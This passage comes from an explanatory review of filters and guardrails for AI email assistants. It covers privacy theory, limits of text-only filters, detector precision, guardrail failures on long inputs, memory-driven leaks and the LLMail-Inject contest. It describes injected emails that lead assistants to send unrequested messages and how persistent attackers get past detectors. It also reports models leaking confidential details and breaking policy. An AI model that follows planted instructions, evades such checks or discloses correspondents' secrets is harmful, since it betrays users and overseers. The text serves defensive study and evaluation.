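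New technology makes disagreement more likely. As Diamantis describes the method, an analyst first finds an older setting that resembles the new one, as scholars did when they compared search engines with public libraries. An email assistant resembles a secretary, who knows a great deal and stays discreet, but it also resembles a search box, which returns whatever matches. The two comparisons support different rules for Priya's note. Nissenbaum has since concluded that an analyst can skip the precedent, map the five parameters and go straight to the interests, values and purposes. This avoids a bad analogy, but the analyst must still weigh those considerations, and Rule expects people to weigh them differently. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025), which draws on the theory, notes that norms do not govern every possible flow, so some cases may have no answer.

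These objections count more against using the theory as a decision procedure than against its claim about which facts matter. People can disagree about whether Alice may mention the illness and still agree that her job, Bob's relation to the firm and the terms of the original note are relevant. Nissenbaum cites two large studies she ran with Kirsten Martin, in which people judged short descriptions of information practices. Their judgements depended on all five parameters, and descriptions that left some out could be interpreted in different ways. She allows designers to fix some parameters in advance in a narrow setting, such as an access system for a hospital. They can fix fewer for a mailbox that mixes clients, colleagues and family.

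### Identical text, opposite decisions

If the right decision depends on facts outside the text, a filter without those facts must sometimes fail. Xiao (2026) proves this in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*. In the proof, a "world" *w* contains everything relevant to a decision: the user, the recipient, the trusted policy, the task, the retrieved records and the proposed reply. The filter receives only the visible text *O*(*w*), which consists of the task, the records and the reply. *Auth*(*w*) is 1 if the reply is permissible and 0 otherwise.

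Two worlds can have the same visible text but opposite correct decisions, so that *O*(*w*₀) = *O*(*w*₁), *Auth*(*w*₀) = 0 and *Auth*(*w*₁) = 1. For example, two firms may hold the same email containing an engineer's mobile number, receive the same request from a client and produce the same draft reply, but only the second firm lets clients have staff numbers. A deterministic filter treats both drafts alike, so it is wrong about one of them. A filter that chooses randomly does no better on average. If it allows the reply with probability *p*, it is right with probability *p* at the second firm and 1 − *p* at the first, so its average accuracy over the pair is ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½ for any *p*.

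Xiao built 64 such pairs from synthetic contact details, with the text in each pair identical byte for byte. A rule that always gave the same answer got 64 of the 128 cases right, while a rule that consulted the policy got all 128 right. These scores follow from how the pairs were built, and Xiao presents them as an illustration, separate from the paper's experiment on planted instructions.

The proof covers any function of the same input, so it still applies if the filter has better-worded instructions or a larger model. The remedy is to give the filter more input, which could be the trusted policy, the recipient's credentials, or a task description that settles the question. For an old message, the missing input might be who belonged to a group in 2019 or when a merger became public. This input has to come from a source the organisation controls. The filter can't rely on a retrieved email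 stating that clients may have staff numbers, because an outsider could have written it. Some restrictive system designs supply policy facts directly.

The proof does not show which mistake the filter makes. A filter that always withholds the number avoids disclosing it improperly but fails the second firm's clients.

Exact duplicates are an extreme case. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, prove a version for texts that are merely similar. Let *g* be the probability that a text-only system accepts a record from a genuine source, and *f* the probability that it accepts an attacker's imitation. Then

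*g* − *f* ≤ TV(*G*, *F*),

where *G* and *F* are the probability distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions match and 1 if they never overlap. Because the system decides from the text alone, its rate of acceptance can't differ by more than the texts do. Fei and colleagues also show that some system reaches the limit, so nobody can prove a tighter one.

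Suppose a supplier sends a notice of new bank details, and a criminal sends a forged notice in the same format. If the total variation distance between genuine and forged notices is 0.2, a filter that accepts 95% of genuine notices must also accept at least 75% of forged ones. This limit is less of a problem for planted instructions. Fei and colleagues point out that text that addresses the model and tells it what to do has no legitimate counterpart, which gives a text filter something to detect.

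The less often the text reveals the outside facts, the more they matter in practice. Wu and Gong (2026) tested this in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* with 120 workplace tasks, half of which would break a company policy. The users were honest, and the files and contact records contained no policy information. Some tasks depended on changes over time, such as a recipient who had left or a lawyer whose engagement had ended. Three contacts shared the name John Chen: a former outside lawyer, a current one and an in-house legal manager.

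Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each broke the policy in 54 to 59 of 60 risky tasks. A check that searched the visible content for sums of money and words such as "salary" caught 40% of the violations. Its accuracy over all tasks was 68.8%, compared with 93.0% for a system that had access to the organisation's records on people and documents. That system still missed 37 of 304 violations, often because its rules did not cover the case.

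The benchmark favours outside facts by design. Wu and Gong removed the policy clues, gave the better system complete records, and compared it with a content check much simpler than commercial DLP software. The 40% is still well above zero, so visible words revealed some of the violations. General rules in the prompt, without facts about particular people and files, also cut the models' violations from 95.3% of risky tasks to 40.7%. These figures count only violations, so part of the improvement could come from models becoming more reluctant to act at all.

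### Small error rates in a large mailbox

A filter can make mistakes even when it has every fact it needs, and it can make several in a single request. As a hypothetical example, suppose an assistant retrieves ten acceptable messages per request and the filter's errors are independent. A filter with a 1.5% false positive rate would flag at least one of those messages in about 14% of requests, and a filter with a 5% rate would do so in about 40%.

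In the earlier mailbox of 1,000 messages, where 2% deserved a flag, about three flags in four were wrong. Attacks may be far rarer than that. Take a mailbox of 40,000 messages, 4 of them hostile, and a filter with 99% recall and a 1.5% false positive rate. On average it flags 3.96 hostile messages and 0.015 × 39,996, or about 600, harmless ones. Only 0.66% of its flags are correct. This percentage is the filter's precision, and the general formula is

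precision = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*),

where *π* is the share of messages that are hostile, *R* is the recall and *F* is the false positive rate. For half the flags in this mailbox to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one false alarm for every 10,000 harmless messages.

*PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, applies the same reasoning to real error rates. The table compares the illustrative filter with one of the benchmark's detectors, which is built on the language model DeBERTa. The benchmark's figures end at 0.1%, so the last figure in the table is extrapolated using the formula.

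| Share of items that are hostile | Precision of the illustrative filter | Precision of the detector in *PIDS-Bench* |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 89.3% |
| 1% | 40% | 43.1% |
| 0.1% | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.66% | about 0.7% |

Precision also depends on what the harmless items look like. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested a detector that examines records of finished agent sessions. It gave a random attacked session a higher score than a random normal one 87.9% of the time. With attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. At that attack rate, precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on the proportion of harmless sessions that were hard to classify. By the same logic, a mailbox full of security bulletins would probably produce more false alerts than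 one full of receipts.

### When errors cluster

The 14% and 40% figures assume independent errors, which is often unrealistic for email. Ten replies in one thread may all quote the same sentence, so a filter that flags it in one reply may flag it in all ten. At one extreme, the filter flags either all ten messages or none. A 1.5% false positive rate then affects only 1.5% of requests but leaves those requests with no grounding data. At the other extreme, no request has more than one flagged message, and the filter affects 15% of requests. This is the maximum, and it is close to the 14% figure for independent errors. The average loss is 0.15 messages per request in every case.

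Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, partly tests the assumption. Liu ran fifteen detectors of planted instructions on 339 harmless items that agents would read during 97 tasks, and counted the tasks in which a detector flagged at least one item. The last column below shows the result expected if errors were independent and every task had the average of 3.5 items.

| Detector | Harmless items flagged | Tasks affected | Expected if independent |
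|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 12.4% | 12% |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 12.1% | 34.0% | 36% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 71% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 71% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 74% |

Assuming that errors are independent gives accurate predictions for three of the results but overestimates the other two, by about 20 percentage points for Prompt Guard 1. Some of the gap may arise because the number of items varies between tasks. Errors did compound in this test, but a filter's error rate per message does not fully determine how many requests it disrupts. The rates per message also varied widely, from zero for two detectors to 78.5% for the worst, so the illustrative rates of 1.5% and 5% should not be taken as typical.

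### Reducing the cost of false alarms

A filter with low precision can still be worth using. In the mailbox of 40,000, there are about 151 false alarms for each hostile message caught. Blocking everything the filter flags is worthwhile if a missed attack does more than 151 times as much harm as one wrongly withheld message. An attack that sends private mail to a stranger could easily exceed that. Many of the 600 false alarms would also do no harm, because no question would ever have retrieved those messages.

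Raising the threshold helps only in part, because no setting can block every hostile message and let every harmless one through when their scores overlap. Instead of removing a doubtful message, the software can rank it lower, so that the model receives it only if there is little else to answer from. This suits messages that may be out of date, but it protects only weakly against hostile mail, because a single hostile message left on the list may be enough for an attack to succeed.

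Asking the user to confirm gives the decision to someone who may know the outside facts. Alice remembers that Priya wrote in confidence, and she can phone a supplier to check a notice of new bank details. But if the filter interrupts 14% of requests, a user who makes 20 a day faces about three interruptions. If hostile messages are as rare among those retrieved as in the whole mailbox, fewer than one flag in a hundred will concern a real attack, and the user will have little reason to keep reading the warnings carefully.

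*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends concentrating checks on high-value decisions, where attacks can make up a larger share of cases. For instance, more false alarms may be acceptable when the check is a callback before a large transfer than when it blocks routine calls. An email assistant that followed this advice would ask before sending a file outside the firm but not before summarising a newsletter.

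### How often the hard cases occur

These arguments depend on frequencies that theory cannot supply. Abbasi and colleagues expect successful hijacks to be a small and unknown share of real sessions, but attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples in the evaluations they audited. Xiao warns that the paper's false positive rates are not estimates of the rates in real email, because half of its legitimate tasks involved heavy copying. Wu and Gong compare their benchmark to the unit tests that programmers use to expose particular faults. For hostile mail, an organisation can at least calculate precision over a plausible range of attack rates, as recommended in *Evaluating Deception*.

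Even a plausible range is hard to find for the privacy cases. To count how often an old message is appropriate for a new reader, a researcher would have to examine real mailboxes, work out people's roles at the time, and ask the correspondents what they had expected. Some of them will have changed jobs and addresses. Letting a researcher read their messages would also share the messages in a way they never agreed to.

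## How filters and models handle ordinary retrieved text

Real mailboxes are hard to study, so researchers have tested filters and models mostly on encyclopedia articles, invented correspondence and one company's old email. The retrieved text in these experiments is ordinary and contains no planted instructions. Some of the users' requests are harmful, but a reliable filter would give the same result with or without the retrieved text.

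### Five Wikipedia passages and a changed verdict

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a guardrail model's verdict on a query changes when retrieved text is added. ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation.) The researchers took 6,795 harmful queries from seven existing test sets and used a keyword search to find five passages of English Wikipedia for each. Five guardrail models then judged every query twice, once alone and once with the passages. Three were versions of Llama Guard, which Meta trains to classify text as safe or unsafe. The other two, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, are general models from OpenAI that received the same classification instructions.

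A flip is a case in which the two verdicts differ. If *g*(*x*) is the verdict on query *x* alone, *g*(*x*ᴿ) is the verdict on the same query with its passages, and *N* is the number of queries, then

flip rate = (number of queries for which *g*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*ᴿ)) / *N*.

This measure is easy to calculate because it doesn't require labeled queries. But it counts a corrected mistake the same as a new one, so She et al. also calculated the share of flips that went from right to wrong.

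The guardrails were also tested as output filters. Eight language models answered the queries using the passages. Each guardrail judged each answer twice, first with the query alone and then with the query and its passages.

| | As input filters | As output filters |
|---|---|---|
| Items judged | 6,795 queries | 54,179 answers |
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five guardrails | 3% to 24% | 5% to 15% |
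| Share of flips from right to wrong | 72% | 64% of 150 flips checked by hand |

Every query in the input test was harmful, so these figures also show how many more harmful queries a guardrail missed. If *F* is the flip rate and *n* the share of flips from right to wrong, the miss rate rises by *F* × (2*n* − 1). Llama Guard 4 had a flip rate of 24%, and about 90% of its flips were from right to wrong, so the passages raised its miss rate by roughly 19 percentage points.

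The hand-checked sample for output filters is small, at 30 flips per guardrail, and the results varied a lot between guardrails. For Llama Guard 4, 80% of the sampled flips were new mistakes. For Llama Guard 3 only a third were, so the passages corrected its mistakes more often than they caused new ones. A guardrail's stability in one position also doesn't reliably predict its stability in the other. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable input filter and the least stable output filter.

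She et al. also ran 1,569 queries that sound alarming but are innocent. Adding retrieved passages changed the input filters' verdicts on about 14% of them, and this time only a third of the changes were from right to wrong. The passages had made the guardrails more lenient overall, which reduced false alarms but let more harmful queries through. One explanation they offer is that guardrails associate dry, informative text with safe content. If so, a mailbox full of routine notices might have the same effect, and one full of angry complaints might have the opposite.

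A single passage was enough to cause most of the flips. GPT-oss-20B, as an output filter, had a flip rate of 12.4% with one passage and 15.5% with eight, and the other guardrails' rates rose by no more than 1.5 percentage points. Passages picked at random also caused flips, though usually somewhat fewer in the output test. A search by embeddings in place of keywords lowered the rates but left the pattern the same. (The first passage arrives together with a template that tells the model how to use the documents. The experiment doesn't separate the two, so part of the effect may come from the template.)

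Neither remedy tested by She et al. came close to solving the problem. Letting GPT-oss-120B reason at length before its verdict lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs. GPT-oss-20B often reached its output limit while reasoning and gave no verdict in around 20% of cases. A prompt telling the guardrail to ignore retrieved passages reduced flips in all five output filters and three of the five input filters, but it raised the share of flips that were new mistakes in four of the five input filters.

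A developer can avoid the input problem by giving the input filter only the user's request instead of the whole prompt. The guardrails did better in this condition, but the retrieved messages then need a separate check. It is harder to keep retrieved text out of an output filter, because the filter needs the sources to check whether an answer is faithful to them.

These numbers don't apply directly to email. Wikipedia paragraphs are edited, impersonal and self-contained, and most people never ask their email assistant for the kinds of harmful help in these test sets. Developers have also released new guardrails since these tests.

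### Newer guardrails and longer prompts

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested fifteen guardrail configurations, including several recent models. They placed a short text, labelled safe or unsafe, inside harmless Wikipedia text and increased the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. The table gives each guardrail's recall on the unsafe texts.

| Guardrail | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
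|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict setting) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 83.0% | 70.1% | 32.4% |
| NemotronGuard V3-8B | 78.1% | 36.9% | 16.9% |
| Llama Guard 4-12B | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% |

The middle column is probably the most relevant to email, since thirty messages of 140 words come to about 4,200 words. At that length, some guardrails had lost very little and others had become nearly useless. Across all fifteen configurations, recall fell by an average of 50 points between the shortest and longest inputs. The share of safe texts that the guardrails accepted fell by only 1.3 points on average, so longer prompts mainly cause guardrails to miss more harmful text.

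To test whether length itself lowered recall, Chen and colleagues filled the space with copies of the unsafe text instead of harmless text. Recall fell by 18 points, compared with 51 points in the matching test with harmless filler. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution, the shrinking share of the input that was unsafe. They traced this effect inside six of the models by measuring attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input. Between the shortest and longest inputs, attention to the unsafe text fell by a factor of three to five. The model's score for the answer "unsafe" dropped towards its score for "safe", and once it fell below that score, the guardrail let the text through.

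Real chat conversations, which resemble email more than Wikipedia does, had the same effect when used as filler. Average recall for the six guardrails fell from 68.7% to 27.3% over the same range of lengths.

This seems to conflict with the finding that extra passages made little difference, but the two experiments covered different lengths. The first stopped at ten passages, while in the second the stronger guardrails had their steepest losses well beyond 4,000 words. The studies also agree about particular models. Llama Guard 4 was the most sensitive to added passages in the first and among the weakest in the second, and OpenAI's open models held up comparatively well in both.

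A fairly simple remedy for dilution is to cut the input into segments of 64 to 512 words, check each one separately, and flag the whole input if any segment fails. Chen and colleagues chose the segment size by input length and used the method only where it helped. With chat as filler, this raised the six guardrails' average F1 score from 47% to 71%. (F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).) An email assistant could use the messages themselves as segments. Checking segments separately takes more computing and produces more false alarms, which add up over segments as they do over retrieved messages.

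Some filters fail on long prompts because a length limit cuts off the text they are supposed to check. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examined a guardrail meant to detect answers unsupported by their sources. Its input began with the retrieved passage, followed by the question and the answer, but the guardrail processed only the first 256 tokens. In every input longer than 1,000 tokens, this limit cut off the entire answer.

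### Whether retrieval makes the answering model less safe

The model that writes the answer has its own safety training, which retrieved text may also weaken. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five Wikipedia paragraphs per question. A separate guardrail, Llama Guard 2, classified each answer as safe or unsafe. Retrieval markedly changed the behavior of eight of the eleven models, with large increases in unsafe answers. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for four models, with the retrieval results split by whether the paragraphs contained harmful material.

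| Model | No retrieval | All five paragraphs safe | At least one unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Unsafe paragraphs led to unsafe answers much more often than safe ones did, but they were retrieved for only 5.3% of the questions. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 31.5% of those questions and 7.9% of the rest, or about 9.2% overall (0.053 × 31.5% + 0.947 × 7.9%). Questions with safe paragraphs account for 7.5 of those 9.2 points, so filtering the collection perfectly would have prevented less than a fifth of this model's unsafe answers.

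An and colleagues read a sample of the answers drawn from safe paragraphs. Sometimes the model put innocent information to harmful use, and sometimes it added knowledge from its training, despite instructions to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training teaches a model to refuse a question asked on its own but doesn't cover summarising documents on the same subject. Gemma-7B looks like an exception, but it also declined 22.2% of harmless questions, so its safety came partly from being unable to use the documents at all.

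A more controlled experiment supports only part of this. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) gave five small open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. All five gave the most unsafe answers when the documents included the answer. When the documents were on topic but lacked the answer, three models gave unsafe answers at roughly the same rate as without documents, or a lower one. A fourth model's rate rose slightly, and only Qwen-2.5-7B became much less safe. Every model was safest with random documents, partly because the models replied that the documents didn't contain the information.

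Harmless context alone does not generally cause unsafe answers, at least in these five models, although it can in a particular model. The choice of judge also affects the figures. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used three guardrails as judges. Agreement between pairs of them ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. An and colleagues relied on one judge. Their test included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, two leading models of the time that newer models have since replaced.

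Few mailboxes contain instructions for making weapons. In email, the equivalent of a document containing a harmful answer is a message that gives a colleague's salary or diagnosis, and the harm depends on who receives it.

### Facts that move from one correspondent to another

In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues studied this kind of harm in office assistants that store past correspondence and retrieve parts of it for later replies. In one of their examples, an assistant at a medical practice holds notes on a diabetic patient's treatment and her family's heart disease. A second diabetic patient asks about medication, and the reply includes the first patient's details. The search worked as designed, because the first patient's records were relevant to the question.

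The study used two invented email collections of about 4,000 messages each, one for a medical practice and one for a university registrar. It also used mailboxes from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron's email grew more sensitive as the company neared collapse, and violations accumulated even for an assistant that remembered nothing. Counting violations as an assistant works through such a mailbox therefore doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

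Al-Tawaha and colleagues therefore kept the test emails fixed. After every 200 messages they froze the memory and gave the assistant the same 40 emails to answer, without letting it store them. The same model answered each email twice, with the memory and without it. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if a judge model flagged the first answer, found the second one safe, and the unsafe content could be matched to something in the retrieved text. If *U*(*x*, *ℓ*) is 1 when all this holds for test email *x* after *ℓ* stored messages, and 0 otherwise, the violation rate is

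*q*(*ℓ*) = (1/40) × Σ *U*(*x*, *ℓ*), summed over the 40 emails.

The study compared eight ways of organising the memory. In most of them the rate rose as the memory grew, and shuffling the stored messages did not stop the rise, so the amount of material mattered more than its order. In the invented collections, systems that searched a long history by meaning reached rates of about 30% to 50%, while a system that kept only the latest messages mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. On the Enron mail, rates ranged from about 5% to 15%.

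Systems that retrieved summaries also tended to do worse than those that retrieved original text. In one case, two emails offered severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 to two employees. The software summarised them as a range for European staff, and when a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000. That figure appears in neither email, so a filter that compares drafts with restricted messages would find no match.

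These percentages do not estimate how often an assistant would fail in normal use. Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose the test emails from those that had caused a violation in a pilot run, and a random set showed the same upward trend at lower rates. They also counted outdated facts and unauthorised promises as violations, as well as disclosures. The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, flagged too many violations. When people reviewed 855 pairs of answers, they confirmed only 81 of its 161 memory-induced violations, though they found none that it had missed. On the Enron mail they confirmed about two thirds, which would lower the range to roughly 3% to 10%, but this correction is based on nine flagged cases. The reviewers found confidentiality breaches in 62 of the 855 answers written with memory, or about 7%, while the judge had reported 156.

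Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's mistakes do not depend on memory size, and therefore raise the rates without creating the trend. This is less obvious for one type of mistake, treating a person's own records as someone else's, because a larger memory contains more of those records to confuse.

The paper also describes a monitor that, before the model writes anything, compares the names and details in a request with those in the retrieved messages. It caught 97.0% of violations in the medical collection and 98.4% in the registrar's. Its F1 scores were 0.692 and 0.573, which imply a precision of roughly 54% and 40%, so about half of its warnings would have been false. The paper proposes either removing only the suspect messages or answering without any memory, and the first would be less of a loss to the user.

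A further test used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in agents that help software developers. Adding harmless, unrelated notes to memory made the agents more likely to expose passwords and similar credentials in all seven combinations of model and platform tested. The test had only twenty tasks, though, so GPT-5.4's rates of 10% on one platform and 30% on the other represent two and six tasks, respectively.

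### Tests of privacy judgment

*PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who tells a colleague in confidence that he is about to resign. When he later asks his assistant to write to his manager about future goals, it drafts a message saying that he has accepted another job. Standard masking of personal data would not have caught this disclosure.

The benchmark consists of invented communities whose members have emails, chats, purchase histories and conversations with AI assistants. Each secret has a list of people allowed to know it, so the benchmark can identify both leakage and "over-secrecy", which means withholding a secret from someone entitled to it. In tests of five models, the assistants leaked a secret in 15.80% of conversations on average, and the highest reported rate was 26.56%. A system prompt that asked for attention to privacy lowered the average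 to 5.12%.

These rates could be too high or too low for ordinary email. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues counted a leak only if the assistant revealed the whole secret, which leaves out partial disclosures. But the questions came from a language model instructed to find the secret, and in some conversations it kept asking after a refusal, which few clients do. The privacy prompt left the search unchanged, so the secrets still reached the model and were protected only if it followed the prompt.

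A lower leakage rate may simply mean that the assistant has become less useful. PrivacyLens, an earlier benchmark, deals with this by combining two scores, as *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. A judge model rates the helpfulness of each action from 0 to 3, and the "adjusted leakage rate" counts leaks only among actions that score 2 or 3:

adjusted leakage rate = helpful actions that leak / all helpful actions.

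Suppose one assistant writes 100 replies, of which 40 are helpful, and 10 of the helpful ones leak something. A second assistant also writes 100 replies, of which 90 are helpful, and 15 of those leak. If the unhelpful replies leak nothing, the first assistant has the lower leakage rate, 10% against 15%. But its adjusted rate, which counts only helpful replies, is higher, at 25% against 17%. The first assistant seems more careful overall because 60 of its replies are unhelpful and leak nothing.

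Both measures depend on recognising a leak, and some leaks are only hints. *InferPriv* (2026) tests whether a curious recipient could infer something sensitive from a reply that never mentions it, such as a draft asking Bob to move a meeting to a week when Priya will have more energy. The benchmark compares each reply with one written without access to the sensitive fact, to check that the hint came from that fact. In leading models, leaks by inference were substantially more common than direct disclosures. A privacy prompt reduced both kinds but did not eliminate leaks by inference.

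### What a test on real mailboxes would need

In three quite different experiments, instructions in a prompt reduced flipped verdicts, leaked secrets and revealing hints, but a meaningful share of each remained. This limit is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one benchmark. However, all three experiments used artificial material, and none shows how large the remaining share would be in someone's actual mail.

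To measure it, a researcher would need a random sample of the requests people really make. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a privacy benchmark for computer-use agents, warns against reading its leakage rates as estimates of harm to real users, because its scenarios are deliberately difficult. The researcher should then run each request at least twice, with and without the retrieved messages, as in the flip-rate and memory experiments. A third run that removes only the sensitive message would show whether a hint in the draft came from that message. The researcher would also need to record useful facts that the filter kept out of the answer, which the mailbox's owner is best placed to notice.

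The sample would have to be large. If an assistant handles *n* independent requests without a leak, the true leakage rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. Forty requests without a leak are compatible with a rate of 7%, and it takes about 300 to lower that upper limit to 1%. Requests from the same mailbox resemble one another, so a real test would need more requests than this, and they would have to come from many people.

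An organisation could run the test on its own systems, have employees judge drafts based on their own mail, and publish only the counts. The employees know who received each message, but they may misjudge what the sender expected. The organisation could ask a sample of senders about sentences they wrote, which would not show the messages to anyone new. Their answers would probably differ between workplaces. *Capable but Careless* makes the same point about its own labels and advises adapting the norms to the people who will use the system.

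## How well filters detect hostile instructions in email

A random sample of ordinary requests would reveal little about hostile email, because attacks are rare and attackers change their wording when a filter stops them. Researchers therefore need people who are trying to get past the filters. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest, organised largely by Microsoft researchers, that paid prizes for getting past them. In two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions to a simulated email assistant.

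### A contest against a simulated assistant

Each participant wrote an email to a fictional user whose assistant could read and send email. The user then made a fixed request, such as asking for a summary of recent messages. An attack succeeded if the hostile email reached the model, no detector flagged it, and the assistant sent a message the user had not requested, with the recipient and content the attacker wanted.

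The four levels differed in what the assistant read. At level 1 it summarised the two latest emails, and at level 2 the ten latest. Both sets included the hostile email. At levels 3 and 4 the user asked about a topic and the assistant retrieved the ten best matches, so the hostile email had to rank among them. Level 4 also required the assistant to send out a profit forecast found in another message.

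The contest had five defence settings. The first used Prompt Shield, a Microsoft text classifier that detects prompt injections. The second used a language model as a judge. The third used TaskTracker, which compares the model's internal activations before and after it reads the email to estimate whether it has drifted from the user's task. The fourth used spotlighting, which marks retrieved text as data, and the fifth combined all four. The organisers set each classifier to flag fewer than 5% of harmless messages in a test set that included 300 synthetic emails. The first phase had 40 combinations of defences and other conditions, including two models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini.

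The attackers knew how the defences worked, learned after each attempt which steps had succeeded, and faced no penalty for failing, but they could not see the assistant's instructions or answers.

Only about 3,000 of the 371,000 submissions in Phase 1 succeeded, less than 1%. Detectors flagged 183,000 submissions, and in 21,400 of those the assistant had produced exactly the message the attacker wanted. The detectors therefore stopped about 88% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The assistant tried to send a message in response to 19% of flagged emails and 4% of unflagged ones, so escaping detection seems to have made an attack less effective.

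### High recall and determined attackers

Teams put different amounts of effort into different combinations, so Abdelnabi and colleagues also measured the share of teams that eventually beat a defence, out of those that tried. The table shows this share for GPT-4o-mini at level 4 and, across all levels, the average number of failed attempts before a team's first success. It also shows each defence's recall on emails that had made the assistant use its sending tool, and its false positive rate on real mail. Ranges cover different versions of a detector.

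| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Failed attempts first | Recall, Phase 1 | Recall, Phase 2 | False positives, Enron mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 | 60.4–67.8% | 42.5–48.7% | 0.0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | – | – | – | – |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 | 76.1–94.9% | 89.6–99.8% | 4.0–5.7% |
| Model judge | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% | 96.5% | 5.0% |
| All combined | 16.6% | – | 99.8% | – | 10.0% |

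The judge caught 99.4% of the Phase 1 attacks, yet nearly a third of the teams that tried to beat it at level 4 succeeded. Both figures can be true because a team can keep trying and needs only one success. If each email had a 0.6% chance of passing and the attempts were independent, a sender who made 506 attempts would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one past the judge. A real sender would get less feedback than the contestants, and hundreds of strange emails to one person would probably attract attention. The number of attempts is still useful to know because it shows how much work an attacker must do to get past a defence.

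The text classifier probably had low recall because many of the attacks resembled ordinary work email. Real colleagues also write "please send the report", so a classifier that uses only the words may have little basis for telling the two apart. TaskTracker and the judge had more information to use.

To strengthen the defences for Phase 2, the organisers changed the classifier, the judge's prompt, the TaskTracker models and the assistant's instructions, and added a blocklist of earlier attacks and their paraphrases. Nobody beat the full combination on GPT-4o-mini, but because the organisers made these changes together, the result doesn't show which ones helped. The attacks also changed. When Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the older text classifier on the Phase 2 emails, its recall fell from 60.4% to 42.5%.

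### False alarms on real mail

In the recall test, the text classifier, TaskTracker and the judge flagged none of the synthetic harmless emails. To check whether this held for workplace mail, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the detectors on 1,000 random messages from the Enron archive. The judge flagged 5.0%, and the two TaskTracker versions flagged 4.0% and 5.7%. The text classifier flagged none, so its true flagging rate for mail of this kind is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

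The Enron results are more relevant to an email archive than the synthetic ones. The synthetic messages were short, while the Enron messages were much longer and contained the forwarded threads, inline replies, signatures and everyday requests that are common in old mailboxes. Enron collapsed long before anyone had an AI email assistant, so it is safe to treat every flagged Enron message as a false alarm. The collection is limited because it comes from one company and predates modern newsletters and automatic notifications.

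Combining the detectors doubled the judge's false positive rate, from 5.0% to 10.0%. At the higher rate, if errors were independent, the detectors would wrongly flag at least one email in about 65% of requests that retrieved ten harmless emails. But the combination also reduced the share of Phase 1 attacks missed from 0.6% to 0.2%, or from roughly 150 emails to 50. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider the 10% rate too high for a deployed system without further calibration.

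The recall and false positive figures may have been measured at different thresholds. The recall test used 0.99 for the classifier and TaskTracker, while the Enron test used the thresholds from the contest. An organisation choosing a detector would need both figures at the same threshold.

### The same attacks on later models

A detector matters less if the main model doesn't follow planted instructions. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from the contest on models that the contest had not used. GPT-4o followed the instructions in 58% of the attacks, GPT-5 mini in 47%, and GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting in 22.8%. Meta SecAlign, which Meta trained to resist prompt injection, followed them in 32%.

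These rates are far higher than the same models' results on older benchmarks. SecAlign stayed below 5% on two of them, and GPT-5 reached at most 0.2% on tests with agents. Those benchmarks reuse a few attack templates across many scenarios, and Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that developers have fitted their defences to the templates. The contest emails came from hundreds of people who tried many different approaches.

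The current version of the paper adds a test on newer models. GPT-5.4 generated 500 new hostile emails from a list of techniques that had worked in Phase 2. GPT-5.4-mini obeyed 90 of them (18%) and GPT-5.2 obeyed 10 (2%). Nobody revised the emails that failed, so a persistent attacker might succeed more often. The 2% can't be compared with GPT-5's 22.8% to measure progress, because the emails were different.

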